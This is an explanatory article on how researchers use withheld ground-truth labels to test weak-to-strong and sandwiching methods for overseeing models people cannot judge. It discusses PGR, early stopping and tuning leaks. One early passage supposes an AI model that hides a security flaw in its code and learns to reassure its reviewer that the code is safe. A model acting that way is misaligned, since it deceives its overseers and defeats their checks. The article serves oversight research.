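# Held-out ground-truth labels in tests of alignment methods for tasks humans cannot judge

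## Background: testing a method for tasks whose answers nobody can check

An alignment method is a technique for getting an AI model to do what its developers or users intend. Researchers are developing some of these methods for tasks so hard that no person can tell a good answer from a bad one. They therefore test the methods on easier tasks, where a dataset records the correct answers. They withhold these answers, the *ground-truth labels*, from the method while it runs, then use them to score it. A single test of this kind is fairly easy to interpret. The results become harder to interpret when researchers use the score to change the method and then score it again, because the labels have then influenced the choice of method.

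### Where human feedback runs out

A standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then reinforces the answers that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes a case where they could not, in which a model more capable than any human writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer would have to judge whether the code does what the user wanted and is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), even experts would find such code very hard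 to understand.

Suppose a model writes code with a flaw that lets an outsider into the system. A reviewer who misses the flaw rates the code highly, and training reinforces the behavior that produced it. Averaging ratings from more reviewers corrects for careless slips, but not for a kind of flaw that all of them miss.

Suppose the developers invent a new training method and want to know whether it worked. They ask the new model whether its code is safe, and it says yes. The reviewer is no better able to check that answer than she was during training, so she gives the same mark to an honest model and to one that has learned to reassure her. Human feedback therefore fails as a way to test the method as well as a way to train the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the basic problems of *scalable oversight*, the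 search for supervision that stays reliable once models match or exceed people: humans by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that need such supervision, so it is hard to verify that any proposed method works.

### The substitute experiment

To test a method meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check, researchers can use a task that does have ground-truth labels and pick a supervisor too weak to judge it reliably. The supervisor uses the method to train a more capable model. The researchers hold back the labels until training is finished, then use them to measure how often the model is right. The supervisor is in the position that people will be in with future models, but nobody will have an answer key then, as the researchers do in the test.

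Burns and colleagues made the supervisor a small language model. In this design the *weak supervisor* is the less capable model (in other experiments, a person) whose imperfect labels train the stronger one. For every task they carried out three training runs:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, that is, trained it further, on ground-truth labels for the task. This gave them the weak supervisor. They then had it label examples that it had not trained on. Its answers, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*.
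2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on ground-truth labels instead. This is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

All three models then answer the questions in a *test set*, labelled examples that researchers use to score a model but never to train it.

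The first run can fairly use ground-truth labels to train the supervisor because the student learns only from the supervisor's answers. The labels give the small model partial competence at the task, just as a human supervisor would already know something about it.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related examples, such as several candidate answers to the same question, in the same half. Otherwise the supervisor could see a question in training and later label another answer to it, and the weak labels would be better than the supervisor's real ability warrants.

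The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family in three settings. The largest consisted of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions and balanced so that guessing scores 50%. In the second, the model had to find the best first move in chess puzzles, with 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student, and 5,000 for scoring. In the third, the model had to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater had preferred. The "ground truth" there is itself a human preference, including any errors the rater made. In any of these settings, errors in the dataset's labels limit how accurate the test can be.

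The hope is that a student can do better than its supervisor because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant ability, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. But the student might instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers, since it is trained to do that. Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the rater-preference task, however, when the student was far larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the ground-truth labels often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first pass through the data, because the student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. This fault in the training of a single model is called *overfitting to weak labels*.

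### Performance gap recovered

A student's accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. Whether 70% is good depends on how accurate the supervisor was and how accurate the large model could have been. Burns and colleagues therefore measure where the student falls between those two scores, and call the result the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

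If a weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong student scores 70% and the strong ceiling is 80%, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. The student has closed 10 of them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor on every test question also scores 60%, which gives a PGR of 0, and a student that matches the ceiling gets 1. PGR can also fall outside that range, since a student at 58% gets −0.1 and one at 82% gets 1.1.

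When Burns and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, students recovered more than 20% of the gap on the language tasks even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Students usually recovered about 10% on the rater-preference task and close to zero with the smallest chess supervisors. Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective on the language tasks to also reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the weak labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

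Anyone who reports a PGR should also report the three scores behind it, because PGR is a ratio and a small gap makes it unstable. On a test set of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Even without the errors in the other two scores, this gives the PGR a standard error of about 0.07 if the gap is 20 points. If the gap is 4 points, the standard error is about 0.36, which makes the PGR close to worthless.

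The ceiling can also go out of date. In one experiment Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the chatbot conversations, leaving out the raters' preferences, and only then on the weak labels. The extra step helped models trained on ground-truth labels as well, so they gave the ceiling model the same step before they computed PGR. To see why this matters, suppose that such a step lifts the student from 70% to 74% and the ceiling from 80% to 84%, with the supervisor still at 60%. Against the old ceiling the student's PGR is 0.7. Against the new one it is about 0.58, and the difference has nothing to do with better use of weak supervision. (In the actual experiment an improvement of roughly 10–20% in PGR survived the correction.)

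### Sandwiching: the same device with people

A year before the OpenAI study, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed a version with people rather than a model as supervisors, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They based it on a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that had not yet been tested. The design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who are worse at the task than the model, have to get reliable work out of it, while experts, who are better at the task, take no part until the end.

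Medical advice is one example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any single clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated and false material. The test is whether people without medical training can get the model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text. Clinicians judge the outcome afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues describe the full protocol as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different ways of aligning the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then review its behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision, which serves as the strong ceiling. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They want a technique that lets the inner loop succeed "on the first attempt", without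 the experts' verdict to guide it. The non-experts' decision to stop is therefore part of the test. They need good grounds for believing that they have succeeded, so a high score is only a partial success if they could not have vouched for it themselves.

For a first trial Bowman and colleagues simplified this a good deal. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the labels of existing datasets replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school, university and professional subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Every participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a separate 100 without it. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

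| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model did better than either did alone. This makes the design usable because it shows that the participants needed help and could benefit from it. If anything, the MMLU comparison slightly favors the model alone, since its best prompt contained five questions with their correct answers. If the unaided participants are the weak supervisor and the expert estimates are the ceiling, the PGR formula gives about 0.55 for MMLU and 0.63 for QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues did not compute these values, and they are not comparable with those from the OpenAI study. The ceiling here is the estimated performance of other people, whereas Burns and colleagues used the same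 model with better labels. The MMLU ceiling of 90% is also only a guess at how a committee of experts would do.

The trial also shows how easily researchers can end up using the answers in an experiment of this kind. In each group of five, one participant did far better unaided than the rest, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because a supervisor who can do the task alone is not a weak supervisor. That is reasonable, but they needed the ground-truth labels to identify these participants, and they acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless.

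They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The participants seem to have learned little about the subject matter from this, since their accuracy rose by 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions. But the feedback removed much of the intended difficulty of sandwiching, because participants no longer had to recognise without an answer key that a way of working had become reliable. For later experiments, the researchers planned to let people practise on a different task from the one being evaluated.

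### The answer key and its absence

Ground-truth labels make this research possible because they let researchers measure how well a weak supervisor can get good work out of a stronger model. When both supervisor and student are models, the measurement is also quick. Burns and colleagues list this speed among the advantages of their design, along with its working for any pair of models and any task without recruiting participants. The design was still in use in 2026, when Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported results from a small teacher model and a larger student, still measured in PGR.

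Scoring a method against ground-truth labels is quick, so researchers tend to do it often. Burns and colleagues write that they checked their students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. A researcher who tries forty variants and keeps the best has used the labels to choose a method, even if no student was trained on them. That variant may have scored best partly because it happens to suit those particular labels, tasks or models. This is *overfitting to the evaluation*. It differs from overfitting to weak labels, in which a model learns its supervisor's errors during training, because it comes from the researchers' choice of method and can happen even if no student has learned a wrong label.

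An ordinary test set gives limited protection, because it comes from the same task and the researchers repeatedly look at its scores. Burns and colleagues therefore also set aside their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods. Below, a *development task* is one whose ground-truth scores the researchers look at while they change the method. A *held-out task* is a whole task whose ground-truth scores nobody looks at until the method is final, and a *held-out model* is one on which nobody tries the method until then.

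Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no ground-truth labels for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate, and they gave themselves access to labels only for science and evaluation. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog distinguishes "outcome-gradable" problems, where a score can separate good results from bad, from problems that are not. It argues that weak-to-strong supervision, as researchers study it today, is outcome-gradable, and that a general solution to it would open a way to solve the problems that are not. This argument holds only if the method still works on those problems. If a team chooses a method with the help of an answer key and then applies it to a million lines of code that people cannot evaluate, it will have no further score to show that it chose badly.

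## Which uses of the ground-truth labels keep the experiment valid

The experimenter may use ground-truth labels to measure a method, but the method itself may not depend on them. One way to check is to imagine a second team that has the method's written instructions, the questions, the weak supervisor and the strong model, but no answer key. The method follows the rule if that team could carry out every step. A step that requires knowing how many answers the strong model got right would break the rule, because nobody will know that on a task people cannot judge.

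In a footnote, Burns and colleagues defend their use of ground-truth labels "for scientific and evaluation purposes" and disclose that they checked against ground truth many times. Evaluation needs little defence, but the scientific purposes are broader. For example, the researchers fine-tuned large models on weak labels and then used ground-truth labels to fit a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a probe on the same models before fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. Nobody could align a superhuman model this way, because fitting the probe requires the correct answers. But the experiment still soundly shows that training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the models' activations.

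Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, set a stricter rule. They compare methods for getting truthful answers out of a language model with no labels for the task at hand, or with labels only for a much easier task. During training, a method may not use even the overall proportion of true and false examples, because this would give it information about the labels without showing it any of them. Ceilings may use such information, and they score the methods against the labels of a separate test set.

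In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers meet the labels at roughly seven points:

| Use of the ground-truth labels | Valid? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weak supervisor | Yes | The student learns only from the supervisor's answers, on examples the supervisor did not train on |
| Training the strong ceiling | Yes | The ceiling serves only for comparison |
| Scoring the finished student | Yes | Nobody changes the student or the method in response and then reports the same test again as fresh |
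| Early stopping (choosing the step at which training ends) | No | Researchers may report it as an illustration, if they say that it used the labels |
| Tuning settings, such as a learning rate or a filter threshold | Only on development tasks | The settings, or a label-free rule for finding them, carry over unchanged to the held-out tasks |
| Choosing among methods | Only on development tasks | The main evidence comes from held-out tasks or held-out models |
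| Deciding that the method is good enough to stop work | Only on development tasks | The same as for choosing among methods |

The experiment stays valid when thousands of ground-truth labels are used to train the supervisor. These labels only affect how competent the supervisor is, and the formula for performance gap recovered (PGR) subtracts the supervisor's score.

The risk with the ceiling is that training gets too little out of the ground-truth labels, which sets the ceiling too low and inflates the PGR. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PGR of 120.5% for a student that scored 81.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reported figures imply that the supervisor scored about 74.8% and the ceiling about 80.4%. Since the student beat the ceiling, the ceiling was not the best the large model could do.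 If better training on the labels had raised the ceiling to 84%, the same student would have had a PGR of about 73%.

A team that revises its method until the score looks good, and then stops, has used the score to choose the final version, even though stopping doesn't change the method itself.

### Splitting the data

Much of this can be enforced through the way researchers divide the data. The research group EleutherAI repeated the OpenAI experiment with openly available models, a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, and divided each dataset into four parts:

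| Part of the data | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | Ground truth | Train the weak supervisor |
| Student's training set | Weak | Train the strong student |
| Validation set | Weak | Choose when the student's training stops |
| Test set | Ground truth | Score the models |

Researchers are most likely to make mistakes with the validation set. In ordinary machine learning it contains correct labels, and people use it to decide when to stop training and to compare settings. Here it must contain the supervisor's labels, errors included, because a real supervisor would have nothing better. Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training in their language tasks. Training for a fixed number of passes through the data, without early stopping, is also valid. They did this for chess (five passes) and for predicting raters' preferences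 (one pass).

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI kept related examples in the same half of a dataset, which also serves the rule. Otherwise, some of the ground truth would reach the student through the supervisor's labels. For the same reason, a chain of supervisors needs new examples at each step. In one chess experiment, the team used a chain (they call this *bootstrapping*) in which a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a still larger one. They drew 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

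Chains of supervisors should also use new examples at each step. In one chess experiment, Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised an even larger one (they call this *bootstrapping*). They drew 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

### Early stopping on the ground-truth labels

Early stopping means ending training before the planned finish and keeping the model from that point. In weak-to-strong training, when to stop can matter a great deal because the student can overfit to the weak labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its weak labels perfectly would end at a PGR of zero. Real students see a limited number of examples, once or a few times each, and usually don't copy the weak labels that completely.

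This differs from textbook overfitting, where a model memorizes particular examples it has seen repeatedly. A weak-to-strong student can get worse even before it sees any example twice, because the supervisor's mistakes follow a general pattern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with abundant data, a student whose training stops early enough answers every training example correctly, including those with a wrong weak label. The proof does not cover later training, but in the paper's experiments accuracy often fell after this phase and then levelled off near or below the supervisor's accuracy.

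Burns and colleagues measured how much their students could gain from stopping training at the best possible point. They scored each student against the ground-truth test labels throughout training and took its best score. On the rater-preference task, this typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points over the end of training, a large gain given that students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than with stopping on weak labels, so the valid procedure, stopping on weak labels, achieved roughly a third of the possible gain.

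"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" says that ground-truth early stopping "cheats" and is not a valid method. Early stopping uses ground-truth accuracy to decide which version of the student to keep. The stopping point is then part of the method, and a team without an answer key has no way to find it. Researchers can legitimately plot the same measurements over the course of training to show that students overfit to weak labels, and roughly when.

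The "best" scores are also slightly too high as measurements, as Burns and colleagues note in another footnote. Each score contains some random error from the limited number of test questions. Anyone who picks the highest of many such scores tends to pick a step where the error happened to be in the student's favour, so the true accuracy at that step is probably a little lower. (How large this effect becomes over many checks is a subject of its own.)

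Researchers can avoid inflated scores by dividing the test data in two, using one part to choose a model and the other to score it. *WOODS* (2022), a set of tests for models that have to cope with unfamiliar kinds of data, includes a procedure of this type. Choosing the model this way is still cheating because it requires the test answers. *WOODS* therefore does not accept such selection as valid in practice, though it can give insight into how an algorithm behaves.

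Burns and colleagues used ground-truth early stopping for insight in this way. When they combined it with extra training on the text of the chatbot conversations, PGR on the rater-preference task rose to about 30–40%, similar to the other tasks. They present this as an illustration of what optimal stopping could achieve. They are less careful in OpenAI's summary of the study, where they list "optimal early stopping" among other approaches that show "signs of life" without mentioning in that sentence that it needs the ground-truth labels.

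The experiment also had a constructive use, since it showed how much there was to gain from reducing overfitting by valid means. For large differences in size between supervisor and student, stopping on ground truth beat stopping on weak labels by 15 points of PGR under ordinary fine-tuning. With the confidence-based training objective, the advantage shrank to roughly 5. The new objective had removed most of the overfitting that perfect stopping would have avoided, and it did so without looking at the ground-truth labels. (Whether it is entirely independent of them is less clear.)

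### Tuning settings on the ground-truth labels

Besides the stopping point, researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and how strictly to filter out doubtful weak labels. If they choose these for a task by its ground-truth scores and then report those scores, they have done the same thing as with early stopping.

How much can this matter? An older line of research, weakly supervised learning, gives an uncomfortable answer. Its methods train models on cheap and unreliable labels, for example from keyword rules or from crowd workers. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, noticed that these methods seemed to need only weak labels, while their developers used a separate set of correct labels for stopping, tuning and similar purposes. They re-ran five such methods on eight language datasets and varied the labels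 available for choosing the settings:

- With correct validation labels, every method did better than the weak labels it had trained on.
- With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat the weak labels, and did no better than with settings drawn at random.
- Two of the five methods could not run at all without validation data.

Nearly all of the methods' apparent benefit depended on correct labels that they were supposed to do without. A handful of these labels was usually enough for most of the methods to outperform the weak labels, and the gains mostly levelled off at around 30 per class. But anyone with that many correct labels could train on them directly. On most of the classification datasets, this worked better than one of the strongest weakly supervised methods once there were 10 to 20 labels per class.

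These results don't transfer directly to language models supervising other language models. Zhu and colleagues used a small, older model, RoBERTa-base, and weak labels from existing benchmarks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, criticize benchmarks in this field for simplistic tasks and badly written labelling rules. The students in the OpenAI study beat their supervisors on nearly every task without using ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training. But in experiments with language models too, a use of labels too small to mention in a summary can be responsible for the whole result.

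The filtering method of Shi and colleagues is a milder case. The weak model answers each maths question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where the most common answer comes up often enough. The trained student then answers the discarded questions, and answers that pass the same kind of filtering join the training data. The researchers found the best thresholds by experiment and report the peak results. They acknowledge that the thresholds vary considerably between tasks and leave automatic selection to future work, so a team without ground-truth labels would not know which threshold to use.

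Results at four first-stage thresholds give an estimate of how much the choice of threshold matters. The larger of the two model families scored between 80.74% and 81.50% on GSM8K, a PGR of about 107% to 120.5%. Because the test set has only 1,319 questions, each accuracy has a sampling standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than the spread between thresholds. Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels scored 75.20%. The method therefore beats ordinary fine-tuning at all four thresholds, and using the ground-truth labels to choose among them affects only the headline figure.

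Research on *domain generalization* ran into the same difficulty earlier. It tests models on kinds of data they did not train on, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some publications did not explain how settings were chosen, so the test images may have been used to choose them. The paper recommends that every algorithm come with its own procedure for choosing settings, and calls an algorithm without one incomplete. By that standard, a weak-to-strong method that fine-tunes on weak labels and stops early must also specify when to stop, for example where agreement with the supervisor's labels on a validation set is highest. There are other substitutes for ground truth in tuning, such as the stopping rule in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), which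 needs no extra data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tolerate *oracle* selection, in which researchers choose settings by accuracy on the test domain, for unfinished algorithms, but they do not consider it valid benchmarking. They say researchers must disclose this access and must not compare the result with a baseline that lacked it. Researchers must also limit the access, because otherwise they could train on the test domain. In their own experiments, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated each algorithm on the test domain 20 times, once per combination of settings. They trained every model for the same fixed number of steps, which ruled out early stopping on the test labels.

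Future supervisors may have a few answers they can trust, each produced by months of expert work. EleutherAI's researchers conclude from their uneven results that someone will have to use a signal "more reliable than naive human supervision" to verify whether a superhuman model has generalized as intended. A method may rely on such labels if the paper states this assumption and reports how many labels the method uses. The fair comparison is then with a student trained on the same number of correct labels. Most of the methods in *Weaker Than You Think* did worse than such a student.

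### A label assumption inside the training objective

The confidence-based objective of Burns and colleagues is a less obvious case, since no individual ground-truth label enters it. For each example, the student is trying to match a mixture of two targets:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The second target is the student's current prediction rounded to yes or no, which pushes the student towards confidence in its own predictions. The weight α rises during the first fifth of training to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students.

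Burns and colleagues adjust the rounding threshold for every batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's answers round to yes, rather than using the more natural 50%. That makes sense if half of the correct answers are yes. This was approximately true in their experiment because they had used ground-truth labels to balance the datasets. When one answer accounted for more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the two answers were equally common.

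Nobody could do the same with a collection of programs whose safety is unknown. Suppose one program in twenty is malicious and the student has to say whether each one is malicious. A batch of 32 then contains one or two malicious programs, but the threshold rounds 16 answers to yes. At least 14 of those answers are wrong, and the objective trains the student to be more confident in them.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the share should come from the weak model's predictions when the classes are unbalanced. That would satisfy the rule, since those predictions are available without ground truth, but it would also carry over the supervisor's bias if, for instance, the supervisor overlooks most malicious programs. Balancing had little effect for most datasets and pairs of models, though it made a significant difference in a few settings. They also report poor results from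 confidence losses on highly unbalanced data. EleutherAI set the threshold to the median of the last 32 predictions, which builds in the same assumption, and found only weak evidence that the objective helps. It beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, with a p-value of 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another. However, the models were much smaller than GPT-4, and the OpenAI results give little reason to expect a large benefit at that size.

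Experiments by Canavan and colleagues suggest that balanced data can hide serious failures in related methods. One task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them got above 0.75. The imbalance could not affect a probe trained only on a separate, easy labelled task, and that probe reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. On maths solutions, the effect depended on which class was missing. Two unsupervised probes did about as well or better when every training example was incorrect, and significantly worse when every one was correct. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so their results are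 only indirect evidence about the confidence objective, but they are reason enough to test it on unbalanced data before relying on it.

### Methods chosen by their scores

One could object that it is arbitrary to let researchers use the labels to choose a training objective but not a stopping point. When a team keeps the best-scoring of forty methods, the labels shape the result, as they do in early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this objection some support when they describe choosing settings as "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model".

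Researchers who use development labels to choose a training objective can then apply that objective to a new task without using its labels. Scoring the result against the new task's ground truth shows how much of the earlier success was particular to the old labels. Stopping training at the step with the best ground-truth score requires labels for every new task, so researchers cannot run the same test on it.

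The dependence is also limited. Picking one method out of forty can transfer at most about 5.3 bits from the labels (the base-2 logarithm of 40), while a student that trains on 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels can learn from up to 1,000 bits. Each further round of revision adds to the total, but a team choosing one method for 22 tasks is far more constrained than a team choosing a separate stopping point for every student on every task.

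I would not lean too heavily on the arithmetic, though, because a little information can do a lot.

Canavan and colleagues are strict about training, but they use labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale means "true", choosing whichever direction gives the higher AUROC. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it turns a score of 0.3 into 0.7, so no such probe can score below 0.5 in that evaluation. In *Weaker Than You Think*, a few labels per class made the difference between methods that worked and methods that didn't.

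Measuring how much a result depends on the ground-truth labels is safer than arguing that the dependence must be small. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) proposes choosing settings once by accuracy on the test domain and once by accuracy on data like the training data, then treating the difference between the two test scores as the possible leak. The 10-point PGR difference between ground-truth stopping and weak-label stopping in the OpenAI study is the same type of measurement. In the 2023 paper, the leak shrank when the experiments used several test domains together, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. By the same reasoning, a single weak-to-strong method used for many tasks has less room to fit the peculiarities of any one answer key than a threshold tuned for each task. For the choice of method itself, the equivalent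 measurement is the drop in PGR from development tasks to comparable held-out tasks, which a team can compute only if it has kept some tasks back.

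## Choosing settings without the ground-truth labels

On a task nobody can judge, a team has to choose its method's settings without ground-truth scores. If the team needs ground-truth labels to find good settings, the method will fail on the tasks it was made for, however high its PGR was in the test.

### Three earlier disputes over tuning

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually simulate the shortage of labels by deleting most of them from a complete dataset. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that researchers often kept all the labels in the validation set. In many papers on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, researchers trained on 1,000 labels but tuned their settings on roughly 7,000, even though anyone who really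 had those 7,000 labels would have trained on them.

A realistic validation set would have been too small to tune on. Oliver and colleagues estimated that it takes nearly 20,000 examples to be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within 1 percentage point of the true one, and the methods they compared often differed by about a point or less. When they cut the validation set to a tenth of the size of the training set, they could no longer tell the methods apart. They also gave the baseline, a model trained only on the labelled examples, as many tuning trials as the other methods. An earlier paper had reported that one semi-supervised method reduced the error on a standard image dataset from 34.85% to 12.36%. In Oliver and colleagues' comparison, the same method reduced it from 20.26% to 16.37%, although they used a different network.

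Few-shot prompting, in which a language model sees a handful of solved examples in its prompt, had a similar problem. The model's accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt is worded, and Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that earlier work had chosen the wording with many extra labelled examples. They used only the five examples in the prompt. For each candidate wording, the model predicted each example from the other four, and they kept the wording with which the model gave the correct answers the highest probability. Across nine models and 41 kinds of factual question, this closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen wording beat the average in only about 56% of cases.

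In domain generalization, tuning could even decide which method seemed to win. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to ignore cues that change from one kind of data to another. One of their datasets was Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose color is such a cue. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kind of data, in percent, depended on the labels behind the choice of settings:

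| Labels used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Examples like the training data | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples like the test data | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Choosing settings with labels from the test domain gives IRM a lead of almost 12 points, but a real user would not have those labels. The lead disappears when the settings are chosen with labeled data that resembles the training data.

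### Agreement with the weak labels

The simplest substitute for ground truth is to set aside some of the weak labels and choose the setting whose student agrees with them most often. This works if the supervisor's errors are random. Suppose the supervisor gets 30% of yes-no questions wrong, with no pattern that a student could learn. A student with a true accuracy of 80% then agrees with 62% of the weak labels, and one with 90% agrees with 66%. The better student still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 4, so the team needs about six times as many validation examples to detect it.

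Real supervisors make systematic errors, which a student can learn. For example, a supervisor might answer 700 of 1,000 yes-no validation questions correctly, where the strong ceiling is 90%. A team tries a long and a short training run. The student from the long run copies many of the supervisor's errors, while the student from the short run corrects more of them.

| | Copying student | Correcting student |
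|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the supervisor is right (of 700) | 680 | 650 |
| Right answers where the supervisor is wrong (of 300) | 60 | 180 |
| True accuracy | 74% | 83% |
| PGR | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Agreement with the weak labels | 92% | 77% |

The copying student agrees with the supervisor on 92% of the labels (680 correct and 240 wrong), and the correcting student agrees on 77% (650 correct and 120 wrong). Each time a student corrects the supervisor, its agreement falls. The team therefore picks the copying student, whose PGR is 0.45 lower than the correcting student's. A perfect student would agree with only 70% of the weak labels and rank below both.

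How much this matters depends on how much of the supervisor's error the students learn. The OpenAI students lost 10 points of PGR when training was stopped using weak labels. The older methods that Zhu and colleagues tuned using weak labels did no better than with random settings.

### Ground-truth labels on easier examples

People who supervise a superhuman model will still know the answers to easier questions, so they could use those questions to choose settings. They would be assuming that the best setting for easy questions is also the best for hard ones.

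The two students above show how this can go wrong. Suppose the supervisor gets 95% of the easy questions right, and each student copies and corrects at the same rates as before. The copying student now scores 93.3% and the correcting student 91.2%, because copying does little harm when the supervisor is rarely wrong. In this example, the copying student scores higher whenever the supervisor is right on more than about 90% of the questions. The team would therefore choose the wrong setting, even though the easy labels are all correct.

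The team can learn more from the same labels by separately scoring the easy questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The copying student answers 20% of these correctly, and the correcting student answers 60% correctly. This method still assumes that a student that corrects the supervisor's mistakes on easy questions will also correct its mistakes on hard ones.

Models that do well on familiar data do not always do well on unfamiliar data. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research comparing accuracy on the two. In some cases the two accuracies rose together almost in a straight line, while in others they were unrelated or even negatively correlated. In Colored MNIST, correct labels from familiar data led to poor settings for unfamiliar data.

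### Consistency and confidence

A team can also ask the student each question in several wordings and choose the setting under which its answers change least. This assumes that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. Results from image classifiers give this some support. One method in Oliver and colleagues' comparison trains a model to give the same output for randomly altered versions of an image, and it reduced the error on house numbers from 12.83% to 7.19%. But that is evidence for using consistency as a training objective, which is different from using it to choose settings.

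A student that answers yes to everything is perfectly consistent. Asking about the opposite statement as well would expose this student, but not one that has learned a systematic error. If the supervisor overlooks one type of security flaw and the student has learned to do the same, the student will call code with that flaw safe however the question is worded.

Choosing the most confident student assumes that models are more confident when they are right. The criterion fails when the setting itself changes the confidence. For example, a team that used it to choose the weight α in the OpenAI confidence objective would tend to pick the largest value it tried, because a larger α pushes the student to be more confident.

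Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, use the spread of the predictions instead. They train a probe on a model's internal activations to predict how likely the model's answer is to be correct. They assume that only easy questions are available for training. The model gets nearly all of these right, so an ordinary probe learns to output high confidence every time. Hager and colleagues therefore deliberately weaken the model, either with dropout (random noise in its attention layers) or by training it to unlearn some of the material. They train the probe on the weakened model and apply it to the original.

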